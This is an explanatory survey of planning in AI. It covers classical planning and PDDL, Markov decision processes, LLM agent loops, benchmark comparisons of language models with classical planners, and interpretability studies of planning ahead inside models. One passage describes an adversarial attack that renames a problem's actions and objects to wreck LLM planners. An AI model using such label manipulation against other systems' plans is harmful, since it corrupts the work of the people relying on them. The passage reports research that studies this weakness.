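# Planning in AI agents: carrying out multi-step tasks in simulation, robotics and logistics, compared with generating text

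## What planning is, and how it differs from producing text

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing a sequence of actions, or a rule for choosing actions, based on their expected results. A delivery program plans when it works out the order in which a van visits forty addresses, and a robot's software plans when it schedules opening a door before pushing a box through it. A planning agent is a system that plans and whose chosen actions are then carried out in a real or simulated environment. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) traces the field to about 1966 and the need to give a wheeled robot, Shakey, some autonomy. The Stanford Research Institute developed Shakey's planning program, STRIPS, in 1971. STRIPS chose among actions such as moving to another location, unblocking a door and pushing an object.

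Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also write plans. A chatbot asked how to get a package from Paris to London will probably give a sensible answer, but it won't move the package. This is text-only generation, in which the system produces words in answer to a prompt, takes no action and observes no result. If the same model is connected to a truck, the same words have physical effects. To compare the two cases, it helps to start with the older kind of planning, where every term has an exact meaning.

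### A delivery, step by step

Suppose a truck and a package are both in Paris and the package has to reach London. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) introduces planning with a similar scenario.

A state describes everything about the environment that matters to the task at one moment. Here, that means the truck's location and the package's location. The truck can be in either city, and the package can be in either city or in the truck, which makes six possible states. The description leaves out the weather and the driver's name because whoever wrote it judged them irrelevant.

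An action moves the environment from one state to another. It has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the action can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Helmert (2011), in *The Fast Downward Planning System*, writes out a larger parcel-delivery problem in this style, and the same pattern fits the small one:

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
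|---|---|---|---|
| Load in Paris | truck in Paris, package in Paris | package in truck | package in Paris |
| Drive from Paris to London | truck in Paris | truck in London | truck in Paris |
| Unload in London | truck in London, package in truck | package in London | package in truck |

Three matching actions for the return direction (load in London, drive back, unload in Paris) complete the list. In symbols, if s is the set of facts that hold now and a is an action whose preconditions are all in s, the next state is s′ = (s ∪ add(a)) \ del(a), where add(a) is the set of facts the action makes true and del(a) is the set it makes false.

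The goal is a condition that the final state must satisfy, in this case "package in London". It leaves the truck's location open, so two of the six states count as success. A plan is a sequence of actions that starts from the initial state, never breaks a precondition and ends in a goal state. "Load, drive, unload" is one:

| Moment | Truck | Package |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Paris | Paris |
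| After loading | Paris | in the truck |
| After driving | London | in the truck |
| After unloading | London | London |

The sequence fails if the first two actions are swapped. The truck arrives in London empty and cannot load the package, which is in another city.

Researchers usually write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. A PDDL problem has two files. The domain file defines the kinds of object, the possible facts and the available actions; the task file lists the actual trucks and packages, the initial state and the goal. The drive action might look like this, with question marks in front of the blanks that a planner fills in:

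```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - city)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?from) (road ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (at ?t ?to) (not (at ?t ?from))))
```

A classical planner is a search program that reads the two files and returns a plan. A sound planner is guaranteed to return only valid plans, and a complete one is guaranteed to find a plan whenever one exists. Corrêa and colleagues point out that language models offer neither guarantee, so researchers run the models' answers through a validator, a separate program that checks whether a plan can be executed and reaches the goal.

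### Why finding a plan is hard

Six actions can form 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 three-step sequences. Only six of those meet the preconditions of every action, and only one of the six delivers the package. A computer can try all 216 instantly, but the number of sequences multiplies with every added step. With 10 choices at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences, and a machine checking a billion per second would need more than 3,000 years to try them all.

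Ten choices is also a small number. Aiello and Georgievski give the example of a freight problem with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, where the load action alone has 250 × 250 × 720 = 45 million versions. Many sequences pass through the same states, so a program that records the states it has visited saves a lot of work, but each extra yes-or-no fact can double the number of states. Deciding whether a classical problem has any plan at all is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. No known method is fast on every such problem. PSPACE-completeness describes the worst case, though, and may reveal little about how hard it is to plan an ordinary delivery schedule.

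In practice, planners use guided search. Forward search starts at the initial state, applies each possible action and continues from the resulting states. A heuristic estimates how far each state is from the goal, so the search can explore states with low estimates first. *Learning Classical Planning Strategies with Policy Gradient* (2018) calls this greedy best-first search when the estimate alone decides the order. One traditional family of heuristics measures the distance in an easier version of the problem, in which no action ever makes a fact false. In the truck example, the easier version needs two more actions after the truck is loaded. If the truck drives off empty instead, the easier version needs three: drive back, load, and unload in London, where the truck still counts as being. The real problem would need four. So the search continues from the loaded truck. Helmert's Fast Downward,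 which won the non-optimising classical track of the 2004 International Planning Competition, uses a different heuristic that exploits the fact that parcels depend on vehicles while vehicles depend on nothing else.

### When actions can fail

Classical planning assumes that the planner knows the initial state completely, that each action has exactly one outcome and that nothing changes except through the plan's actions. These assumptions often fail in real logistics, such as when a truck has to cross a border.

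The standard way to relax the assumption of a single outcome is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward, a number that scores what happened. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the system got there. A fixed sequence is no longer the natural solution, because nobody can tell in advance which state will come up. The solution is a policy: a rule that gives an action for each state, or a probability for each possible action. The best policy maximises the expected sum of rewards,

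J = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …],

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less.

Suppose a delivery earns a reward of 20, every action has a reward of −1, and γ = 1. An order to drive gets the truck to London with probability 0.8; otherwise the road is closed and the truck stays in Paris. The obvious policy is to load if the package is on the ground in Paris, drive if it is aboard in Paris, and unload in London. We can calculate the policy's value by working backwards. Once the loaded truck is in London, only unloading remains, so the value is 20 − 1 = 19. For the loaded truck in Paris, the value V satisfies V = −1 + 0.8 × 19 + 0.2 × V, because the truck stays in Paris one time in five. This gives V = 17.75. Loading subtracts 1 more, so the whole task is worth 16.75.

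In open-loop execution, the agent fixes the sequence "load, drive, unload" beforehand and carries it out without observing the results. One time in five, the truck is still in Paris when the order to unload in London comes, so the expected total falls to 0.8 × 20 − 3 = 13. Adding a second order to drive raises the total to 15.2, even though that order is wasted if the first one worked. Adding a third lowers it again. No fixed sequence reaches the policy's 16.75, because the policy chooses each step after observing the result of the last, which is called closed-loop execution. *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains* (2024) makes the same contrast between "(open loop) plans" and policies that map states to actions. Many practical systems combine the two by following a fixed plan until something unexpected happens and then planning again.

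If nothing can go wrong, an open-loop plan, which is carried out without checking results along the way, works as well as a closed-loop one. When steps can fail, the difference between them grows with the horizon, which is the number of steps or length of time a plan or task covers. An open-loop plan of 100 necessary steps, each 99% reliable, succeeds about 37% of the time.

Two complications matter for later cases. First, the agent may see only part of the state, so it has to act on the history of what it has seen. In the text game that *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses as an example, the agent issues the command "go south" and gets back a sentence saying it is in front of a garden, while the rest of the map stays hidden. Second, a person or a system has to supply the probabilities. A person wrote the ones used here, but some systems learn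 them from experience, in the form of a world model.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next one. The probability of a whole text is the product of these:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) = ∏ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

After "The truck drives from Paris to", a model might give "London" a probability of 0.3 and "Lyon" 0.2. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. The first stage of training adjusts the model to make the actual next tokens in a huge collection of writing as probable as possible.

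Generating text can itself be modeled as a Markov decision process. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the tokens so far and the action as the next token, which the environment only appends to the text. In the technical sense, then, a chatbot already has a policy. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the entire reply as a single action, with a horizon of one step. The two descriptions differ mostly in how they count actions, since in both an action only adds text.

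So nothing in the process enforces an action's preconditions. A model can write "unload the package in London" before any line in which the truck leaves Paris, whereas a sound classical planner can't return such a plan.

Reasoning models narrow this gap. They write out long working before the answer, and developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that turn out well. Yang and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as showing that mathematical reasoning improves substantially with rewards a program can check, such as whether the final answer to a problem is right. In its working, a model can try a step, find that it fails and go back, which looks much like search. This can take a lot of text. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced all the meaningful names in their planning problems with random strings, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro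 sometimes hit its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens. Reasoning models now rival specialised planners on some competition problems. But their working is also text, so when a model checks whether the truck is in London, it relies on its own earlier sentences, which are wrong if the road was closed that morning.

### From text to action

Turning such a model into an agent takes surprisingly little. A program reads the model's output, carries out any command it finds there, and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, gave this loop one of its best-known forms, and the core of it fits in five lines:

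```
context = task
while task is not finished:
    action = model(context)
    observation = environment(action)
    context = context + action + observation
```

In one of their set-ups, the environment was Wikipedia and the model had three commands. "Search" returned the first five sentences of an article, "lookup" returned the next sentence containing a given phrase, and "finish" submitted an answer. Between commands, the model could also write thoughts, such as a list of what to look up next. A thought is added to the context but has no effect outside it and returns no observation. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction more generally between text actions, which leave the environment unchanged, and structured actions, which query a tool or change something. The program around the model therefore determines whether a string of words such as "drive to London" is a thought or an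 action.

The loop is closed-loop execution with a language model as the policy. In an early test, Yao and colleagues labelled by hand 200 attempts at questions that required combining several Wikipedia articles. When the model reasoned without looking anything up, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of its failures; with the loop, they accounted for none. But faulty reasoning rose from 16% of failures to 47%, in part because the model got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions, and overall accuracy was slightly lower with the loop (27.4% against 29.4%). The percentages are out of date because the model, Google's PaLM-540B, is old, but the results still show that an observation helps only if the model uses it sensibly.

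The source of ReAct's successes is also disputed. Its prompts contained a few worked examples, and *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes performance in simulated household tasks to how closely those examples resembled the task at hand, rather than to mixing reasoning with action. Trivial changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, could disrupt performance. This is a serious objection to the claim that ReAct made models better at planning, but not to the loop itself, because a model that copies its next action from an example still carries out that action.

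### Three separate questions

Arguments about whether language models "can plan" often run together three questions that need different evidence.

One is whether a model can write a valid plan. A validator settles this, and no truck is necessary.

Another question is whether the model plans internally, meaning that its network represents a later step before the model writes the earlier ones, and that this representation influences them. Researchers have to examine the network's computations to find out. A correct plan isn't proof, because the model may have seen many similar deliveries in training and be reproducing their usual order, and written-out reasoning isn't proof either.

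The remaining question is whether anything carries out the model's outputs. That depends on the software and hardware around the model, and one can find out by checking what the model's commands can reach.

Whether a system plans, whether its plans are valid, and whether they are carried out are separate questions. A route planner that prints directions produces valid plans but doesn't execute them. A thermostat acts on the world without planning. When a language model runs in a loop that executes its output, a bad plan can be carried out exactly as written, whereas the same plan in a chat window wastes a minute of the reader's time.

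A model can be given feedback from earlier steps without having its own actions executed. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models in two main ways. It asks for a complete plan before any action, and it asks for the next action or next few actions given the results of earlier ones. Those results come from trajectories fixed in advance, part of which Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated. In the second kind of test, the model chooses as it would in a closed loop, but its choice goes to a grader and no tool runs it. A high score on such a test is evidence that the model chooses well at single points in a task. Only a live environment can show how the model copes with the consequences of its own mistakes twenty steps later.

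## Written plans checked by a program: language models on planning-competition problems

The most direct way to test whether a language model can write a valid plan is to give it a formal problem, have it write the whole plan, and run the plan through a validator. The model works only from the text of the problem, which a person or a program prepared beforehand, and usually has one attempt.

Between 2022 and 2024, language models failed most of these tests, and a group of planning researchers argued that such models cannot plan. By 2026, the best model in one large comparison solved slightly more competition problems than the best specialised planners. The strength of this evidence depends on which problems were chosen, the names used in them and whether any valid plan counts as a solution.

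### PlanBench and its disguised blocks

Much of the early argument relied on *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark from Arizona State University. It has about 26,250 prompts covering eight skills, such as producing a plan, finding an optimal plan, checking a given plan and replanning after an unexpected change. The problems come from two domains of the kind used in the International Planning Competition, where researchers compare planning programs. Logistics problems involve delivering packages, and Blocksworld problems involve rearranging stacks of blocks on a table with a hand that can hold one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it.

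In one of the benchmark's examples, a red block sits on a blue one, a yellow block sits on an orange one, and the goal is to have orange on red. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote this plan:

```
unstack yellow from orange
put down yellow
unstack red from blue
put down red
pick up orange
stack orange on red
```

The validator starts from the initial state and checks the first action's preconditions: the hand is empty, yellow is on orange, and nothing is on yellow. It then updates the facts and moves to the next line. All six actions pass and orange ends up on red, so the plan is valid. However, the third and fourth lines achieve nothing useful, and the shortest plan has four steps.

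*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports results on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. With no worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 210 (35%) and Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B, the best conventional model, solved 376 (63%). *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) gives a preliminary human baseline of 78% on small Blocksworld problems.

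The researchers then disguised the same problems in a version called Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the names of the actions and facts with misleading words, as if the "load" action in the Paris delivery were called "sleep". The preconditions and effects stay the same, so the change makes no difference to a classical planner. But GPT-4 solved only one of the 600 disguised problems, and LLaMA solved five. Even when the prompt included a key for translating the words back, GPT-4 solved only 10%. That is hard to explain if the model had a general method for solving these problems and the strange vocabulary was the only obstacle.

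### The argument that models retrieve plans

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case against planning by language models in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. They argue that a model does approximate retrieval, producing something that resembles plans in its training data without working out whether the steps fit together. Their main evidence is the disguised problems. If a model recalls what people usually write about stacking blocks, its performance should collapse once the words no longer refer to blocks.

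Kambhampati and colleagues also argue that a language model that answers immediately can't be searching. The model takes a constant amount of time to produce each token, however hard the question is, whereas a search takes longer on harder problems. This objection is much weaker against reasoning models, which can write thousands of tokens of working before they answer. Kambhampati's group anticipated this point, but replied that asking for step-by-step reasoning changes the original question.

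Self-criticism can also make a model's answers worse, even though checking a plan is usually easier than finding one. In an experiment on graph colouring, where linked points must get different colours, GPT-4 did worse when it criticised its own answers, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones.

According to Kambhampati and colleagues, many of the papers claiming that language models could plan confused knowledge about planning with executable plans. For example, a chatbot can write a wedding plan that looks sensible but has two conflicting steps, and nobody notices the conflict because nobody intends to follow the plan line by line.

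The retrieval claim is hard to test, partly because its supporters can also use it to explain successes. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) describes extra training on planning problems as turning planning into "memory-based approximate retrieval". On this view, a model that learns to solve Blocksworld has only memorised more of it. A fair test needs problems that are new, much larger than familiar examples and preferably disguised.

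Some results went against the claim even before models did well on such tests. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (Sel, Jia and Jin, 2025) reports that a prompting method let models beat earlier methods and human baselines without outside help. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked models to write Python programs that choose an action for any state in a domain. Some of the programs worked better when meaningless symbols replaced the names, so that "(at dog kitchen)" became "(p2 o1 o3)". This is the reverse of the PlanBench result. But writing one program for a whole domain is a different task from writing each plan, and Chen and colleagues think the finding needs more experiments.

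### What changed with o1

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Within about a week, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati had run it on the 600 problems. The table gives the number of problems solved when the prompt contained no worked example.

| System | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 | – |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 | – |
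| o1-preview | 587 | 317 | 224 |
| Fast Downward (classical planner) | 600 | 600 | 600 |

The sceptics revised their description of the model from approximate retrieval to approximate reasoning, but they also showed that its performance fell quickly outside the original test set. On 110 larger problems, with 6 to 20 blocks and plans of at least 20 steps, o1-preview solved 23.6%. They made another 100 problems impossible by adding a contradictory goal. The model correctly called 27 of them impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. Running o1-preview cost about $42 per 100 problems, against $1.80 for GPT-4, while Fast Downward took about a quarter of a second per problem on a personal computer. A smaller version of the model, o1-mini, solved only 3.5% of the problems with random strings, according to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024).

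The results also varied widely between domains. Wang, Li and colleagues (*On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models*, 2024) tested o1-preview on six domains, with roughly ten problems in each. It solved every Blocksworld and tyre-changing problem, but none about a robot bartender. All ten of its bartender plans broke one of the domain's rules, which include a rule that the robot needs a free hand to pick up a container. The samples are tiny, but models also failed many problems in a larger study. Goebel and Zips (*Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, 2025) tested nine models on 93 problems from five domains. The best two, o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, solved 63.4%. Fast Downward, with a limit of ten minutes per problem, solved all but two.

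### Pairing a model with a checker

Kambhampati and colleagues still saw a use for language models in planning. They proposed a design called LLM-Modulo, in which a language model writes a candidate plan and a set of other programs, called critics, checks it. One critic might check that every action can be executed, while another might check that the plan meets the user's preferences. If the critics find a fault, their criticism goes into the next prompt and the model writes another plan.

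If the critics are sound, this loop never returns an invalid plan, however unreliable the model is. But it may miss a valid plan that exists, because it can only return plans that the model proposes. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati cite earlier results in which this design solved 82% of a subset of the Blocksworld problems and 70% of Logistics problems, using models that did much worse alone.

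The main difficulty is getting the critics. A validator for PDDL problems already exists, but it needs a PDDL description of the task, and nobody has written one for many everyday tasks. Language models can help by drafting the domain description for people to correct. The critics also check plans only against that description, so they can't catch a plan that uses a closed road unless the description includes the closure.

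Another approach leaves the search entirely to a classical planner and uses the language model to translate a person's request into PDDL. *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models*, by Saraiva and Kirste, does this for work that requires formal guarantees. It cites several studies which argue that language models should make planners easier to use rather than replace them.

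### Eight domains and 360 new problems

In March 2025, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp wrote in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* that language models "fail to plan reliably". They changed their minds after testing newer models on harder problems.

For this comparison, Corrêa and colleagues took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, so that no model could have seen the exact problems in training. The new Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some plans ran to more than 1,000 steps, whereas PlanBench's standard Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. Each model received the two PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains and a short checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, so it could not write and run a search program. A standard validator called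 VAL checked every answer.

The language models were compared with three classical planners, each given 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. LAMA is a common baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu won two tracks of the 2023 planning competition. Corrêa and Seipp helped to build Scorpion Maidu, so they are unlikely to have run it badly or wanted it to lose.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks, ahead of Scorpion Maidu with 234 and DecStar with 227. GPT-5 solved 205, one more than LAMA. GPT-4.1 had managed 20, and GPT-3.5 none. By domain, out of 45 tasks each, the results were:

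| Domain | Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names | GPT-5 | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner | collect spanners and tighten nuts | 45 | 44 | 45 | 30 |
| Childsnack | make and serve sandwiches, respecting allergies | 44 | 40 | 38 | 23 |
| Blocksworld | rearrange stacks of blocks | 34 | 31 | 21 | 29 |
| Floortile | paint a pattern on floor tiles | 25 | 18 | 10 | 21 |
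| Transport | deliver packages by vehicle | 30 | 34 | 27 | 33 |
| Sokoban | push boxes to marked places | 15 | 14 | 15 | 22 |
| Miconic | take passengers to their floors by lift | 36 | 35 | 35 | 45 |
| Rovers | coordinate planetary rovers | 16 | 15 | 14 | 31 |
| All | | 245 | 231 | 205 | 234 |

The overall ranking depends heavily on which domains are included. Without either Spanner or Childsnack, Scorpion Maidu would beat Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both domains have repetitive patterns of action, and a model that finds the pattern can apply it to hundreds of objects. Spanner also misleads some heuristics. Each spanner works only once, but a heuristic that ignores the facts that actions make false treats one spanner as enough for all the nuts.

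In Rovers, on the other hand, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about half as many tasks as Scorpion Maidu, and in Miconic all three planners solved every task. Plan length may be part of the reason. LAMA's longest plan had 1,438 steps in Miconic and 1,194 in Rovers, and a single wrong line makes a plan invalid. Still, GPT-5 produced a valid Miconic plan of 1,729 steps. If errors were independent, a model would need an error rate below about one in 2,500 steps to get a plan of that length right half the time.

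Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks, nearly a third, so anyone using it this way would still want the validator.

### Random names and misleading names

When Corrêa and colleagues replaced the names in the problems with random ones, the number of problems Gemini 3.1 Pro solved fell only from 245 to 231. GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152, DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93, and GPT-4.1 from 20 to zero. Meaningful names still help, but the strongest model does not depend on them the way GPT-4 did.

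Gemini's ability to recognise some of the disguised domains explains little of its result. In its written reasoning, it regularly identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone, so it could have used whatever it had learned about them in training. But it never identified the other four domains, and its total fell by only seven in each group, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the unrecognised ones. Training on similar planning problems in general could still have helped.

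Small differences in the table may not mean much. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks with random names than with real ones. Unless meaningless names help there, its scores probably vary by a few tasks between attempts. Its lead over Scorpion Maidu was only 11 tasks.

Unlike a random string, a real word used as a name in a planning problem can have a misleading meaning. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) searched for the names that would most harm planning performance. They trained a small language model to rename all the actions, facts and objects in a problem, which a second model then tried to solve. They rewarded the small model whenever the second model's plan failed, with a bonus for names far in meaning from the originals. The new names cut planning performance by more than 70%, even on fairly easy tasks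 and for methods designed to be robust. The planning models often seemed to understand the renamed domain but still reasoned badly within it.

The two experiments used different problems, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but together they suggest that strong models can cope much better with meaningless labels than with misleading ones. An attacker who can change the labels in a system's data might therefore be able to spoil its plans without changing the rules.

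### Valid plans, short plans and their cost

All of these totals include any plan that works, however long it is. Corrêa and colleagues did not test optimal planning, which requires finding the shortest or cheapest plan, and they say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage there. The difference is important for a delivery company, since a valid route can waste a lot of fuel.

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, claim that models do well on this too. They work at Google DeepMind and tested the company's own Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld. In the main problems, the model has to build a tower from target blocks, each buried in a different stack. The shortest plan then has a length that anyone can calculate:

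C = Σ 2 × depth(b) + 2 × (n − 1),

where depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of target b, the sum runs over all targets, and n is the number of targets. Each covering block takes two actions to move to the table, and each target except the bottom one takes two actions to put in place. With three targets under 3, 2 and 4 blocks, the shortest plan has 2 × 9 + 2 × 2 = 22 steps.

Bohnet and colleagues write that Gemini 3 Pro followed this optimum with near-perfect precision on problems with more than 100 targets, while LAMA began to fail at around 25. By their figures, though, the model solved about 58% of the problems in this series and only 21% optimally, so roughly a third of its valid plans were the shortest possible. When each stack held two targets, it solved about as many problems but only 10% optimally, and its valid plans were about 25–35% longer than necessary.

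The comparison also puts the planners at a disadvantage, because they had only 60 seconds per problem. A planner that guarantees optimal plans solved none of the problems in that time. The main problems can also be solved optimally without any search by following a simple rule: clear each target, then build the tower. The study is good evidence that Gemini can apply such a rule over long plans, but weak evidence that it can find an optimal plan when there is no obvious rule.

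Language models compare less well with classical planners on computing resources than on coverage. The classical planners in Corrêa and colleagues' study ran on a single processor core and typically solved tasks within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory, over 120 times the planners' memory limit, and the language models used orders of magnitude more energy. This doesn't count against the claim that models can plan, but it is a good reason to try a classical planner first if the problem is already written in PDDL.

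### Newer models and harder questions

PlanBench no longer separates the strongest models well. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash, without an added planning system, averaged about 97% on four PlanBench task sets, two of them disguised. Newer models do not always do this well by themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did much worse alone, but reached 100% on three of the sets and over 90% on the other when the researchers used it inside their PDDL-based system.

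Less capable models, at least, still often fail to recognise impossible goals. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, gave four models, mostly older or smaller ones, 50 tasks in ordinary English and checked the answers against PDDL versions that the models never saw. The best combination of model and prompt wrote valid plans for 78% of the solvable tasks. Across all set-ups, including those in which they acted step by step, the models recognised fewer than 10% of the impossible tasks. More elaborate prompts used 5 to 22 times as many tokens without a clear gain.

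A possible explanation comes from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. They gave open-weight models 1,040 questions about planning problems and looked for patterns in which models got which questions right. Two separate abilities explained the results best. One is checking single steps: whether an action is possible now, and what state it leads to. The other is reasoning about the whole space of possibilities, such as whether any sequence of actions can reach a given state, or which facts must become true in every successful plan. In their statistical model, the chance of a correct answer is the product

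p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty on each, and σ turns each difference into a probability. Because the terms multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other: 0.9 × 0.2 is only 0.18.

Larger models and longer reasoning improved the checking of single steps but did little for reasoning about the whole space. This is consistent with the difficulty with impossible goals, since checking one plan cannot show that a goal is unreachable. However, the largest models in the study had 27 billion parameters, and the pattern may not hold for models as capable as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

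Success on PDDL problems does not automatically carry over to planning in other forms. *MindTopo* (2026) tests models on puzzles about spatial relations such as knots and enclosure. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which outscored the competition planners, scored 4.2% on the planning tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 19.8% and its newer GPT-6 Astra 49.8%. Gemini struggled partly because it did not understand the puzzles, as it scored only 19.2% on questions that required no planning. A model given a PDDL file can skip most of the work of understanding the problem, because somebody has already decided which facts matter and listed every possible action.

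## Planning ahead within a sentence: what happens inside a model that writes a rhyme

Rhyming poetry is a convenient place to study whether a model plans internally, which a validator can't determine. The second line of a couplet has to make sense and end on a particular sound. A model that writes one word at a time could improvise, writing the line first and finding a rhyme only at the end. Or it could choose an ending first and write the line towards it.

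Both methods can produce the same couplet, so researchers look inside the network to tell them apart. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, and a mechanism called attention lets later tokens use the activations from earlier ones. The network can therefore compute something at one point in the text and use it many words later, even if it never appears in the output.

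### The rabbit experiment

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Single neurons are hard to interpret because each usually takes part in several unrelated functions. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate part of Haiku using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at any moment. They labelled each feature by looking at text that activates it, so a feature that responds to rabbits gets the label "rabbit". Then they traced which features had contributed to a given output word. Because the second network is an approximation, they treated each trace as a hypothesis and tested it by changing the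 features' activity in Haiku.

The trace from "rabbit" led back to the newline token, the line break between the two lines. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" there, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped produce "like" in the middle of the second line by activating features for comparisons.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, both the ending and the words leading up to it changed. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, quote one of the new lines: "His hunger was a powerful habit." In another test, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed both candidates and injected a "green" feature from a different poem, intervening on one token at a time. This affected the last word only when they intervened at the newline.

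Finally, they injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after a first line about the moon's gentle light, the "green" injection produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The line no longer rhymes, but it makes sense and leads naturally to its new ending.

The 70% figure measures how well an injected ending controls the line, not how often Haiku chooses an ending in advance on its own. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed some or the model doesn't always plan. They also say their tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are successes. The experiment is strong evidence that Haiku can write towards an ending and sometimes does, but it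 doesn't show how often.

### Preparing for later words, or reusing earlier work

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for why the activations of a model trained to predict the next token contain information about later words. In the first, called pre-caching, the model computes something now because it will be useful for a later token, even if it doesn't help predict the next one. In the second, called "breadcrumbs", the model computes only what helps with the next token, and later tokens happen to benefit from the same information. For instance, representing that a text is about a delivery helps predict both the next word and a word ten places later, so the model doesn't need to prepare for the later word.

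Ordinary training can produce pre-caching because errors at later tokens also adjust the computation at earlier ones. If ℓⱼ is the prediction error at position j in a text of n tokens, training adjusts what the model does at position i to reduce

ℓᵢ + ℓᵢ₊₁ + … + ℓₙ.

Wu and colleagues devised "myopic" training, which keeps only the first term, ℓᵢ. Breadcrumbs can still arise in a myopic model, but its training does not reward pre-caching. The performance gap between a normal model and a myopic one therefore measures how much pre-caching helps.

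The researchers first tested this on an artificial task in which preparing ahead helps. The model read a series of random numbers and sometimes had to return the sum of a sine function over the previous ten. This is much easier if the model computes each sine when the number arrives than if it has to compute all ten at once. In one version, the normal model's error was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. Transformers can therefore learn to pre-cache when a task requires it.

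On ordinary text, preparation mattered much less. A small GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters (adjustable numbers in the network) reached an error of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could use only the current token had an error of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing the earlier text. In a second family of models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the advantage of normal training grew with model size.

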